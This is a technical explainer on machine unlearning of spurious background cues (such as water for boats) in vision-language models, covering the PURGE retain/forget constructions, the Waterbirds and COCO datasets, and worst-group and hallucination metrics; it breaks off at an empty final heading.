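# Splitting Image Data into Retain and Forget Sets by Object and Background, and What Unlearning Then Removes

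## What are retain and forget sets, and how does a background become a shortcut?

Vision-language models take an image and text as input, and the large ones answer questions about the image in words. When asked whether a photograph of an empty lake contains a boat, such a model will sometimes answer yes. Photographs of boats usually show water too, so a model trained on many of them can learn to predict "boat" from the water. Water is the cue here, a background or co-occurring feature that tends to appear with the target object. Predicting the object from the cue instead of from the object itself is a shortcut. This works well enough on ordinary photographs, but it can cause errors when a photograph shows an empty lake or a boat on a trailer.

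Machine unlearning is one proposed remedy. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe it as efficiently removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Early work was motivated by data-protection law, which gives people a "right to be forgotten", because a model trained on someone's records still carries their influence after the company deletes the files. Training a new model from scratch without those records avoids this problem. Kwon and colleagues treat such retraining as the theoretical standard, but it is usually too expensive, so most methods adjust the existing model to approximate the same result. Researchers later used these methods to remove unwanted behaviour, including harmful or biased associations that a model had learned.

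Whether unlearning is used to meet a deletion request or to remove a shortcut, it starts from two sets of examples. Unlearning should remove the influence of the examples in the forget set, or the behaviour they prompt. It should preserve or strengthen the model's behaviour on the examples in the retain set. For a deletion request, the forget set consists of the records of the person who asked. For a shortcut, such as the association between water and boats, somebody has to choose images to represent it, because no single photograph contains the association.

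The fullest attempt to do this for backgrounds is *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which proposes a framework called PURGE. The basic idea is to use a retain set that shows the object without the cue and a forget set that shows the cue without the object. Training then encourages the answer "boat" on the retain set and suppresses it on the forget set.

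### The four cells

We can describe such a split by whether each image contains the object and whether it contains the cue. This gives four cells, each labeled with two letters (Y for yes, N for no), the first for the object and the second for the cue. A boat at sea is YY, a boat on a trailer in a driveway is YN, an empty lake is NY, and a kitchen is NN. One version of PURGE uses YN as its retain set and NY as its forget set, and leaves YY and NN out of training.

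The PURGE paper uses boat and water as its example. It also reports results for 6,332 images in four such cells, using the question "Is there a [object] in the image?" The table gives the figures for LLaVA-1.6-7B, one of the vision-language models in the study, before any unlearning. The last column can be calculated from the accuracy, because every wrong answer is a yes when the object is absent.

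| Cell | Boat | Water | Right answer | Images | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YY | present | present | yes | 1,469 | 60% | 60% |
| YN | present | absent | yes | 1,578 | 52% | 52% |
| NY | absent | present | no | 1,455 | 32% | 68% |
| NN | absent | absent | no | 1,830 | 45% | 55% |

The 32% in the NY cell has to be compared with the NN cell to measure the shortcut, though the PURGE paper reads it as a direct diagnostic. LLaVA answers yes on 55% of the images that contain neither object nor cue, so most of its false answers in NY would probably occur without the cue. The cue effect is the difference in yes answers between cells with the same object status. For LLaVA, the cue raises the rate of yes answers from 55% to 68% when the object is absent, an effect of 13 points, and from 52% to 60% when it is present, an effect of 8 points. Of the other two models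 in the study, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct shows a cue effect of 12 points with the object absent and 5 with it present, and Qwen3.5-9B shows 11 points and roughly zero.

The shortcut is real in these figures but smaller than the headline number implies. Oddly, LLaVA reports the object more often when only the cue is present (68%) than when both object and cue are present (60%). Reliance on background alone would not produce that difference, since the background cue is present in both cases. Sorted photographs also allow only a loose comparison, because a lake differs from a kitchen in many ways besides the water.

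### COCO and Waterbirds

Most experiments on this subject use one of two datasets, and they differ in a way that matters for the cells.

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 real photographs of everyday scenes for the COCO dataset, many of them from the photo site Flickr. They wanted objects in their usual surroundings, so they searched for pairs of objects rather than one object at a time. A search for "dog" mostly returns large, centred dogs, while a search for "dog + car" returns cluttered scenes with several other things in them. They also searched for pairs of a scene and an object. The paired searches made the images richer, but some of the co-occurrence in COCO probably reflects the search terms as well as the world.

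Paid workers then labelled the images in stages. Eight workers looked at each image and marked which categories of object it contained, and a category counted as present if any one of them marked it. Eight workers then placed a cross on the individual objects. Finally, one worker outlined each object, and three to five others checked the outline. The first-stage rule matters here because a test for imagined objects depends on knowing that an object is absent. Workers can still miss a small object, such as a boat on the horizon, but the label is wrong only if all eight overlook it.

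Lin and colleagues describe 91 object types, while PURGE works with 80, the number in current use. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists 80 object categories for COCO and a separate set of 91 "stuff" categories. Stuff means materials without clear boundaries, such as sky, grass or water, and the 2014 paper deliberately left it out. COCO's object outlines therefore show exactly where a boat is but not whether the photograph contains water, so anyone who wants to fill the four cells must get that label from somewhere else.

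In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which they controlled the background of every image. They took bird photographs from CUB, a collection that includes a pixel-level mask of each bird, and labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from another collection, Places. The water scenes were oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, they put 95% of each class on its matching background and 5% on the other.

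| Group | Background | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

An image is aligned when it has the background that usually accompanies its class, and conflicting when it does not. The four training counts come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), and *ExMap* (2024) gives the same ones. They match Sagawa and colleagues' description of their own dataset: 4,795 images in total, 56 in the smallest group, and 5% of each class on the wrong background. LaBonte and colleagues also warn that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels, which they left in place to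 keep their results comparable with earlier work.

If the waterbird is the object and water the cue, the groups map onto the cells as YY = 1,057, YN = 56, NY = 184 and NN = 3,498. The mapping is imperfect because every Waterbirds image contains a bird. "Object absent" therefore means that a landbird is present, and the NY cell contains landbirds on water backgrounds. A retain set of waterbirds without water (YN) would have only 56 original training images.

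### How training turns the cue into a rule

The Waterbirds counts show why a model would use the background. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training set but 85% of the images with a water background, and 98% of the birds on land are landbirds.

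Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to lower its average error over the training set, with every image weighted equally. The background rule removes most of the error, and only 240 images contradict it. Telling a gull from a crow in varied poses is harder to learn, so the model tends to learn the background first. When Kwon and colleagues tracked training on biased data, their model fitted the aligned images early and the conflicting ones later.

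Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in test accuracy. They took an image network pretrained on other photographs and trained it on Waterbirds. After one pass through the data, average test accuracy was already 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 6.7%. That is close to what the pure background rule would produce. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it reached only 60.0% on new images from its worst group. Most likely, it had learned some bird features and memorised many of the training images that didn't fit the background rule, while still using that rule.

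A network can rely on a background shortcut and still have learned what the object looks like. LaBonte and colleagues hypothesize that such networks learn the relevant features but give the background too much weight in the last layer, which turns features into a class. When they retrained only that layer on separate images, sampled equally from the four groups, accuracy on the worst group was 92.4%. This doesn't prove the hypothesis, and they call for more work on it. But the result is encouraging for unlearning, which can do little if the model never learned what a waterbird looks like.

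### Worst-group accuracy

The gap between 93.8% and 6.7% is the reason the field rarely trusts an average here. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of object and background the model handles worst. Suppose a model classifies 100 bird photographs:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 20 | 20 | 100% |
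| Landbird on water | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Waterbird on land | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The model classifies 96 of 100 images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy is 25%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. That group contains only four waterbirds, so getting three of them wrong barely lowers the average.

Small groups also make worst-group accuracy noisy. In the example, classifying one more waterbird on land correctly would raise it from 25% to 50%. To address this, Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds test set so that, unlike in the training set, each class appears equally often on land and on water. The smallest test groups therefore have 642 images each. They then calculated average accuracy by weighting the four group accuracies by the training proportions. Their fully trained network's average of 97.3%, against 60.0% for its worst group, therefore reflects the training set's uneven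 mix of groups. The same network would have a lower average on a test set with even backgrounds.

Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires someone to define the groups in advance. If a model relies on a cue that nobody labelled, such as the blur around a pasted bird, its worst-group accuracy over land and water backgrounds can be high even though it still uses that shortcut.

### Object hallucination and yes/no questions

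In Waterbirds, a model chooses between two classes. Large vision-language models produce free text, where the same weakness appears as object hallucination: the model reports an object that is not in the image, such as a boat when the lake is empty. The shortcut is only one possible source of such reports, as LLaVA's many false answers in the NN cell suggest.

One way to measure hallucination is to have the model describe an image and check the description for objects that aren't in the image. A simpler way is to ask yes/no questions. The tester picks an image with known contents, asks a question such as "Is there a boat in the image?" and classifies the reply as yes or no. If there is no boat, a yes is a hallucination. POPE, a widely used benchmark, works this way and reports several figures, including accuracy, recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms) and the yes ratio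 (the share of answers that are yes).

Accuracy alone can't distinguish hallucinations from missed objects. The PURGE paper reports that LLaVA-1.6-7B, before unlearning, had an accuracy of 67.2% on POPE's Random split, with a recall of 54.5% and a yes ratio of 37.3%. These figures are consistent with a test that has equal numbers of present and absent objects, in which the model falsely answered yes for about 20% of the absent objects and missed 45.5% of the present ones. Most of its errors on this split were therefore missed objects, so a method could raise accuracy substantially without reducing hallucination.

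By the same arithmetic, the untreated LLaVA's false yes answers fall from about 20% on Random to 14% on Popular and zero on Adversarial. They would be expected to rise, because the PURGE paper describes these splits as steps of increasing spurious correlation. Either the Adversarial questions did not push this model toward false yes answers at all, or something is wrong with the baseline figures. In both cases, a gain on that split is very weak evidence that unlearning removed a shortcut.

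## What should be erased: the images, the background, or its link to the label?

A developer who wants a model to stop reporting boats on empty lakes could try to erase the influence of the photographs that taught it to associate water with boats, its ability to recognise water, or its use of water to predict boats. Only the last of these is the shortcut, but the other two are easier to define or test, and an unlearning method can target one of them by mistake.

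### Three possible targets

Unlearning originally meant erasing the influence of particular images, and the standard was a model retrained without them. Training involves chance, so two models retrained on the same images will differ a little. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, therefore define the ideal as unlearned models following the same distribution as retrained ones. This standard doesn't require anyone to specify what the deleted images have in common, so it covers both one customer's holiday pictures and every photograph of a boat at sea.

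Erasing the ability to recognise water would end the shortcut too, since a model can't use a cue it can't detect. But vision-language models also need that ability to describe lakes or to say whether a picture contains water. A tester can check whether unlearning removed it by asking "Is there water in the image?" before and after. For a classifier with no text output, the tester can freeze the network and train a small classifier on its internal features to separate water from land.

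The PURGE paper aims to stop the model from using the background to predict the label. It splits an image into evidence about the object (o) and context (z). After unlearning a concept c such as "boat", P(c | z) should approach zero, so that context alone no longer produces the answer "boat". P(c | o) should stay about the same, so that the model still recognises boats.

The first condition, taken literally, is the wrong target. LLaVA answered yes on 68% of the images that showed only the cue and on 55% of those that showed neither cue nor object. If unlearning reduced the 68% to zero and left the 55% unchanged, the cue effect would go from +13 points to −55 points. Water would then affect the model's answers more than before, but as evidence against a boat. If the aim is to remove the shortcut, the condition should require the same rate of yes answers with and without the cue, both when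 the object is present and when it is absent. Reducing false yes answers in general is also worthwhile, but it is a separate goal.

### What deletion does to Waterbirds

The Waterbirds counts show why we cannot also define this target by deleting the images that carry the correlation and retraining. The table lists five training sets that someone could keep, with shares calculated from the counts.

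| Images kept | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Total | Waterbirds among water images | Waterbirds among land images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 | 85% | 1.6% |
| Conflicting only | 0 | 184 | 56 | 0 | 240 | 0% | 100% |
| 56 per group | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 224 | 50% | 50% |
| Almost no waterbirds on water | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 3 | 3,741 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
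| Almost no landbirds on land | 10 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 1,307 | 85% | 85% |

Deleting both aligned groups, the obvious choice because their images support the background rule, reverses the correlation between background and label and makes it perfect. The remaining images are 184 landbirds, all on water, and 56 waterbirds, all on land. A network trained on them could get every one right by answering "landbird" for water and "waterbird" for land.

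Keeping 56 images from each group removes the correlation but discards 95% of the data. Other subsets also work, because the background stops predicting the class whenever waterbirds make up the same share of the images on water and on land. The last two rows of the table meet that condition almost exactly, but they would produce very different models. The 3,741 images include only 59 waterbirds, so a network trained on them would probably label nearly everything a landbird, while one trained on the 1,307 images would lean toward waterbirds. Each is a model retrained without the correlation, and the idea of deletion gives no reason to prefer one of them as the standard.

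The aligned images also teach the network what the birds look like. Of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set, 1,057 are on water, so deleting those to remove the background rule also deletes most of the examples of waterbirds. A developer could collect new photographs or reweight the existing ones, and the resulting model might be a useful comparison, but someone would still have to choose the mix of images.

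### What makes a cue spurious

A definition of "spurious" might settle what to remove if retraining doesn't. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. This correlation is spurious, but someone could still predict the tides fairly well by measuring the light.

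Machine-learning researchers rarely stick to this definition. In the first round of their survey, Bell and Wang coded 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal account. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious for one of four practical reasons: it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person would not have used it, or it could do social or ethical harm. Often several reasons apply at once, and all four apply to an example Bell and Wang take from an earlier study, in which a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had picked up a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Hospitals place the token slightly differently, so its position gave a clue to how common pneumonia was at each one.

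A common test of causation is to change one thing and see whether another changes. For boats and water, the test gives different results in the world and in a photograph. Draining a harbour would change how many boats float in it, so water is causally relevant to where boats are, but painting the water out of a photograph does not remove the boat. The result is clear for Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% match between birds and backgrounds themselves.

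Another test is whether the cue is stable. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) calls a feature stable if the probability of the label given that feature is the same in every setting, and unstable if it varies. Water is unstable in Waterbirds, where a bird on water is a waterbird 85% of the time in the training set but only 22% in the test set (642 of 2,897 images). The definition is precise, but whether a cue counts as stable depends on which settings are compared. Most boats are photographed on water, so the cue may look stable across ordinary photographs, yet a model that relies on it will still fail on boats in a boatyard.

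Under the last definition, a cue is spurious if it causes errors on a stated task. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) comes close to this. It describes spurious features as ones that co-occur with the class object and are picked up by the classifier, and it concentrates on the harmful ones. Its test uses real photographs that contain the feature but not the object (the NY cell). This definition seems the most useful of the three for choosing a forget set, because the developer has to state what the model is for. If the task is to report whether a boat is in the picture, whatever the surroundings, then reporting a boat on an empty lake is an error, even if water predicts boats almost everywhere else.

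### The case for keeping the cue

Some researchers doubt that such cues should be removed at all. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, point out that in ordinary photographs a bird over the sea is quite likely to be a seagull, so a model that associates the sea with seagulls will often be right. They call spuriousness subjective and want to control how much an edit weakens the association. Their method does this by changing a single weight.

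Suppose a bird photographed on water in the Waterbirds dataset is too blurred to identify. In the training set, the odds that it is a waterbird are 1,057 to 184, or almost six to one in favour. In the test set, they are 642 to 2,255, or about three and a half to one against. Guessing from the background therefore helps on the training set but hurts on the test set, and the model can't tell from the blurred photograph which odds apply.

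Eastwood and colleagues have an answer to that, provided the model gets to see some unlabelled data from the new setting. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a predictor that uses only stable features, and apply it to the unlabelled data to produce provisional labels.
2. Train another predictor to guess those provisional labels from the unstable features.
3. Correct its output for the mistakes in the provisional labels.
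4. Combine the two predictions, giving each its proper weight.

Step 3 corrects for errors in the provisional labels. If e0 and e1 are the shares of each class that the provisional labels get right, and q is the probability of a provisional "yes" given the unstable feature, then the probability of a true "yes" given that feature is (q + e0 − 1) / (e0 + e1 − 1). For example, the provisional labels might be right 75% of the time for both classes, while the feature's link to the label has reversed, so that only 10% of cases with the feature are truly positive. The provisional label will then be "yes" in 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30% of those cases. The formula gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.10, which recovers the true figure without using any true labels.

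Eastwood and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which the stable feature matched the label 75% of the time. The unstable feature matched it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training settings, but only 10% in the test setting. Ordinary training scored 9.9% in the test setting because it relied on the unstable feature. A method that used only the stable feature scored 74.9%, and their method scored 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. The gains on real pictures were smaller. On PACS, a dataset of images in four visual styles, adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points, and on a medical dataset all the methods did about equally well once tuned.

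A spurious cue can therefore carry useful information, but the method for using it depends on conditions that a general vision-language model will often fail to meet. It needs a stable predictor that is better than chance, a batch of unlabelled data from the new setting, and stable and unstable features that are independent of each other given the label. The last condition may be stricter than necessary, since the method worked in one synthetic test where it did not hold. A model that answers a question about one uploaded photograph has no batch to adapt to. LLaVA may not even have the stable predictor. On images without the cue, its accuracy was 52% with the object present and 45% with it absent. These sum to 97%, which is no better than random guessing, where the two would sum to 100% on average. Without adaptation, the model applies the cue the same way everywhere, which Eastwood and colleagues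 also reject as unreliable.

Their result does give a reason to preserve the model's ability to recognize water. A later system could change how it uses that cue if the model still detects it, but not if unlearning has erased it.

### When deletion calls for a new feature

Even ordinary deletion can require adding something to a model as well as taking something away. Dolgova and colleagues show this with a small artificial problem in which a model retrained without a tiny part of the data learns something the original model did not learn.

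Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and three inputs. One input is the shortcut, which always matches the label. The other two are each randomly +1 or −1 before scaling, and only their product matters. It is +1 when their signs agree and −1 when they differ. Neither of these two inputs predicts the label alone, so a model has to combine them, as in the XOR problem. The data come in two groups, and ε is the share in the forget set.

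| Group | Share of the data | Shortcut | XOR product | Scale of the two XOR inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | 1 − ε | matches the label | matches the label | √ε |
| Forget | ε | matches the label | opposite of the label | √(1 − ε) |

The scales make the two groups' effects on the model cancel. How strongly a group pushes the model towards or away from the XOR product depends on its share of the data times the square of its scale. With ε at 1%, the retain set pushes one way with force 0.99 × 0.01, and the forget set pushes the other way with force 0.01 × 0.99. The original model therefore gets no net signal about XOR and learns only the shortcut.

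Deleting the forget set removes the opposing push, so the retrained model learns both features, but at different rates. The weight on the shortcut grows in proportion to the accumulated training signal, while the weights on the XOR inputs reinforce each other and grow exponentially. If training goes on long enough, the XOR feature dominates, however small ε is. The shortcut's weight keeps rising too, and becomes negligible only relative to the XOR weights.

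Dolgova and colleagues then test whether unlearning from the original model gives the same result as retraining. Random relabelling assigns each forget example a label by coin flip and trains on it. The loss on these labels is lowest when the model gives both labels equal probability, so training changes the model until the shortcut and the XOR feature exactly offset each other on the forget examples. But the XOR inputs are large in those examples and tiny in the retain set. With ε at 1%, this balance leaves the XOR feature contributing only one ninety-ninth as much as the shortcut on the retain set. The paper's measure, the ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength, settles at (1 − ε)/2ε, or 49.5 here, whereas under retraining it falls to zero. Training on the retain set at the same time doesn't help, because the random labels still force the same balance.

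Gradient ascent, which raises the error on the forget set, eventually makes XOR dominant, but slowly. The original model is very confident about the forget examples, and the logistic loss has almost no slope where a model is confident and right. Ascent therefore has to cross the same flat region that slowed the last part of the original training. As training time grows, the ratio of ascent time to retraining time approaches a constant below one, which can be arbitrarily close to one if the shortcut is strong or the XOR weights start out small. Time here means the number of small, fixed-size steps. A step over 1% of the data takes much less computation than a step over all of it, so ascent can still take far less computation than retraining.

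It is uncertain how much of this carries over to backgrounds. The shortcut in this construction is correct on every example, including the ones that remain, and the deleted examples matter because they had masked a second feature. Photographs of boats at sea don't mask the appearance of boats in this way. Still, the proof shows that matching a retrained model can involve more than weakening something the original model learned.

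### Eight methods on CIFAR-100

In the same paper, Dolgova and colleagues tested real networks. They trained ViT-Tiny, a small image model pretrained on a large photo collection, on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. The classes fall into 20 broader groups. They deleted one class from each group, 20% of the data, and compared eight unlearning methods with retraining.

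Dolgova and colleagues looked at internal features as well as answers, because two models can give the same answer for every image and still change differently with further training. Updating the last layer on one image also changes the outputs for other images, depending on how similar their internal features are to those of the first. If one model groups pictures by background and another by the bird, correcting a single mistake will change different sets of answers. Dolgova and colleagues prove that one such update can be enough to make the two models' answers differ.

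Their measure takes the features that recur across 20 retrained models and estimates how many of them are missing from the unlearned models, giving stronger features more weight. A score of zero means every feature has a match. To see whether missing features matter, they froze each network and trained a new last layer on Flowers-102, a dataset of flower photographs.

| Method | Accuracy on deleted classes | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | Missing features on Flowers-102 | Flowers-102 accuracy |
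|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Influence Unlearning | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation Unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 65.4% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
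| Random relabelling | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Seven of the eight methods pushed accuracy on the deleted classes below 3%, so they passed the usual check. But their accuracy on flowers ranged from 75% to 86%, against 90% for retraining. This drop generally grew with the share of missing features, although NegGrad+ did better than expected from its score. Influence Unlearning came closest to retraining on flowers, but only because it had barely changed the model, which still classified every deleted image correctly. Good transfer is therefore weak evidence of successful unlearning unless the model has also forgotten the deleted classes.

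A correlation across eight methods is weak evidence, so Dolgova and colleagues also put the missing features back into networks that had gone through SalUn, which updates only selected weights. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, but adding random features did not. The missing features therefore probably account for much of the loss.

One of their additional experiments is closer to the problem of backgrounds. They picked 20 classes of marine animals and plants and deleted a marine image only if its border was clearly blue, or a plant image only if its border was clearly green. The forget set contained 2,320 photographs, 4.64% of the training images. Here too the unlearned networks could differ from retrained ones in their features. But they were still judged against the retrained model, and no one had established that retraining without those photographs stops a network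 from using blue to recognise fish.

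## How are the two sets built from masks, cue labels and model answers?

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* describes three ways to build the retain and forget sets. PURGE-D uses object outlines to cut photographs apart. PURGE-H sorts images by whether the model answers correctly, and PURGE-M sorts them by whether the object and a cue are present.

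PURGE-D turns a photograph of one empty rowing boat on a lake, with no dock in view, into two training images. PURGE-H puts the same photograph in the retain set if the model detects the boat and in the forget set if it doesn't. When water is the cue, PURGE-M leaves the photograph out of training because it belongs to the YY cell.

### PURGE-D: cutting the photograph in two

COCO's outline of the boat gives a mask, a grid with 1 at every boat pixel and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the photograph by the mask leaves the boat on a black background. This image goes into the retain set and stands in for the YN cell. Multiplying the photograph by one minus the mask leaves the lake, with black where the boat was. This image goes into the forget set and stands in for the NY cell.

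Everything outside the outline counts as background, so nobody has to label the water. But this means that oars lying on the bank or a trailer parked by the shore also count as background, like the lake. The forget set also gets extra photographs without the object, which the PURGE paper calls hard negatives without describing how to choose them.

Blacking out an object leaves its outline in the image. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, showed this with a photograph of a howler monkey in a tree. They asked Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, whether something was wrong with the image. It found nothing wrong with the original, but after they blacked out the monkey, it described an animal's silhouette floating in the air. Qwen2-VL divides an image into blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. When they instead dropped every block that touched the monkey before the model processed the rest,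 it again found nothing wrong.

However, the outline does not always change the answer to a yes/no question. Hosseini and colleagues removed the target objects from photographs in HardImageNet, a collection chosen for its strong background cues, and counted how often models still reported the objects.

| Model | Black mask, strong cue | Black mask, weak cue | Dropped blocks, strong cue | Dropped blocks, weak cue |
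|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 53.1% | 35.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.2 | 44.0% | 27.3% | 31.5% | 20.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.5% | 31.3% | 45.7% | 34.6% |

Llama-3.2 reported the missing object more often when a black outline remained. Qwen2-VL's rate hardly changed, and LLaVA-1.6 reported the object slightly less often. All the rates are high, and Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the images being unlike anything in the models' training data.

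The hole may matter more in training than in testing. If training suppresses "yes" on thousands of images with black holes and encourages it on thousands with black surroundings, a model can meet both objectives by learning to recognize the edits. It could also learn to ignore the outline of a boat. Neither change would affect its answer for an ordinary photograph of an empty lake.

### Filling the hole

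A variant of PURGE-D uses inpainting, which fills the hole with generated content that matches its surroundings. The retain image stays the same, a boat on black. For the forget image, the procedure has five steps:

1. Convert COCO's outline into a mask and apply the filters in the table below.
2. Enlarge the mask by about six pixels on each side, using a 13 × 13 kernel, so that no rim of the boat survives. Smooth its edge and make it black and white again.
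3. Cut out a square around the boat with 40% extra context, between 224 and 640 pixels wide.
4. Fill the masked region with LaMa, an inpainting network, and paste the square back into the photograph.
5. Measure the average colour change in a ring around the filled region. Discard the image if it exceeds 45, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| Filter | Limit | Boats it excludes |
|---|---|---|
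| Share of the image that the mask covers | 1.5% to 20% | Specks on the horizon and boats that fill the frame |
| Overlap with any other labelled object | at most 0.08 | Boats carrying passengers of any size |
| Labelled objects in the image | at most 10 | Boats in busy harbours |
| Distance from the edge of the image | more than 3.5% | Boats cut off by the frame |
| Solidity | at least 0.40 | Boats with thin, spread-out outlines |

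Solidity is the fraction of an object's convex hull (the shape a rubber band would make around it) that the object fills. Overlap is the area two bounding boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a boat's box is 200 × 120 pixels and a passenger's 40 × 60 box lies inside it, the overlap is 2,400 / 24,000 = 0.10, and the filter rejects the photograph. If the passenger is instead a child with a 40 × 45 box, the overlap is 0.075 and the photograph passes. LaMa then paints out the boat but leaves the child on the lake.

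Our empty rowing boat would pass the filters if it were the right size, but its reflection and wake lie outside the mask, so they could remain in the edited image as good evidence of a boat. The listed filters also don't require it to be the only boat in the picture. If a second boat floats farther out and the procedure removes only the nearer one, the forget set will contain a photograph for which "yes" is the right answer.

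The filters therefore tend to keep isolated, medium-sized objects in fairly simple scenes. This makes the edits more believable, but it excludes many of the cluttered photographs that COCO's creators sought. The PURGE paper describes the filters only for the inpainted version, so it is unclear whether the masked version also uses them.

The paper is also inconsistent about labels. In its main text, both views are labeled "yes". Training encourages that answer for the boat and suppresses it for the lake, and the model is trained to answer "no" on a separate set of images without the object. In the appendix on inpainting, the background views have no label.

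### PURGE-H: sorting by the model's answers

PURGE-H uses COCO's annotations to determine whether an image contains a boat, then prompts the model with "Is there a boat in the image?" Images the model answers correctly, whether yes or no, go into the retain set. Images where it misses a boat or hallucinates one go into the forget set, and training suppresses those wrong answers. This is the only one of the three constructions that deliberately forgets answers on images that contain the object.

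PURGE-H then removes the boat from the photograph, and the model answers the question again. The paper doesn't define how to combine the two answers. Each of its four cases uses one label and one answer, so the simplest reading is that the edited copy counts as a separate example with no boat in it. This reading fits a later quality check, in which the object should be absent from every edited copy. The table follows the rowing boat example under that assumption.

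| Answer on the original | Answer after removing the boat | Original goes to | Edited copy goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | retain | retain |
| yes | yes | retain | forget |
| no | no | forget | retain |
| no | yes | forget | forget |

In the second row, the model's answer did not change when the boat disappeared, so its first "yes" may have come from the water. PURGE-H would still retain that answer, and training would reinforce it. A rule based on both answers in the pair could exclude such photographs. The paper's appendix describes the retained cases as "consistent predictions", but it defines them with the same four cases, so it remains unclear whether PURGE-H uses such a rule.

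PURGE-H also ignores whether the cue is present. The PURGE paper treats every hallucination as a prediction made purely from context, but its own four-cell results contradict this. Applying the PURGE-H rule to those 6,332 images, with LLaVA's answers, would put about 3,340 of them in the forget set. These would include about 1,345 missed objects, 1,007 false "yes" answers on images with neither object nor cue, and only 989 false "yes" answers on images with the cue but not the object. Within this last group, LLaVA's cue effect of 13 points corresponds to about 190 extra errors, or 6% of the forget set.

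Judging by these figures, PURGE-H is a general method for correcting a model's mistakes. That could be very useful, and it may well reduce hallucination more than a narrower split would. But an improvement after PURGE-H training would be little evidence that the link between water and boats had weakened.

### PURGE-M: finding a cue and filling the cells

PURGE-M is the construction introduced with the four cells: it retains YN and forgets NY. Both sets carry the answer "yes".

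For the cue labels that COCO lacks, PURGE takes its method from SpurLens, the system that Hosseini and colleagues built to find cues automatically. For boats, it works like this:

1. GPT-4, a language model, lists objects or background elements that often appear in photographs of boats.
2. Further questions to GPT-4 remove unsuitable suggestions, such as parts of a boat or things that a detector would struggle to find.
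3. OWLv2, a detector that can search for anything named in words, looks for each cue in each image. The image's score is the confidence of the best match, or zero if there is none.
4. For each cue, the system takes the images with the highest and lowest scores and asks the model under study whether they contain a boat. On COCO, Hosseini and colleagues used 100 images at each end and three wordings of the question.
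5. The system subtracts the share of "yes" answers at the low end from the share at the high end and picks the cue with the largest difference.

The system runs steps 4 and 5 separately on images with and without the object. The difference, measured at the extremes of a ranking, shows how much the cue helps recognition when boats are present and how much it increases hallucination when they are absent.

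The PURGE paper reports nine candidate cues for each object, whereas Hosseini and colleagues asked for 32 before filtering. This difference is hard to explain because the PURGE paper also describes its settings as the SpurLens defaults. A shorter list would be faster to test but more likely to omit the most important cue.

The filter questions can also remove an important cue. In one, the system asks GPT-4 whether all or almost all boats have the proposed feature, and keeps the feature only if GPT-4 answers no. This excludes hulls, as it should, but it might also exclude water. The more reliably a background accompanies an object, the more likely this filter is to reject it.

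### Is water the cue for boats?

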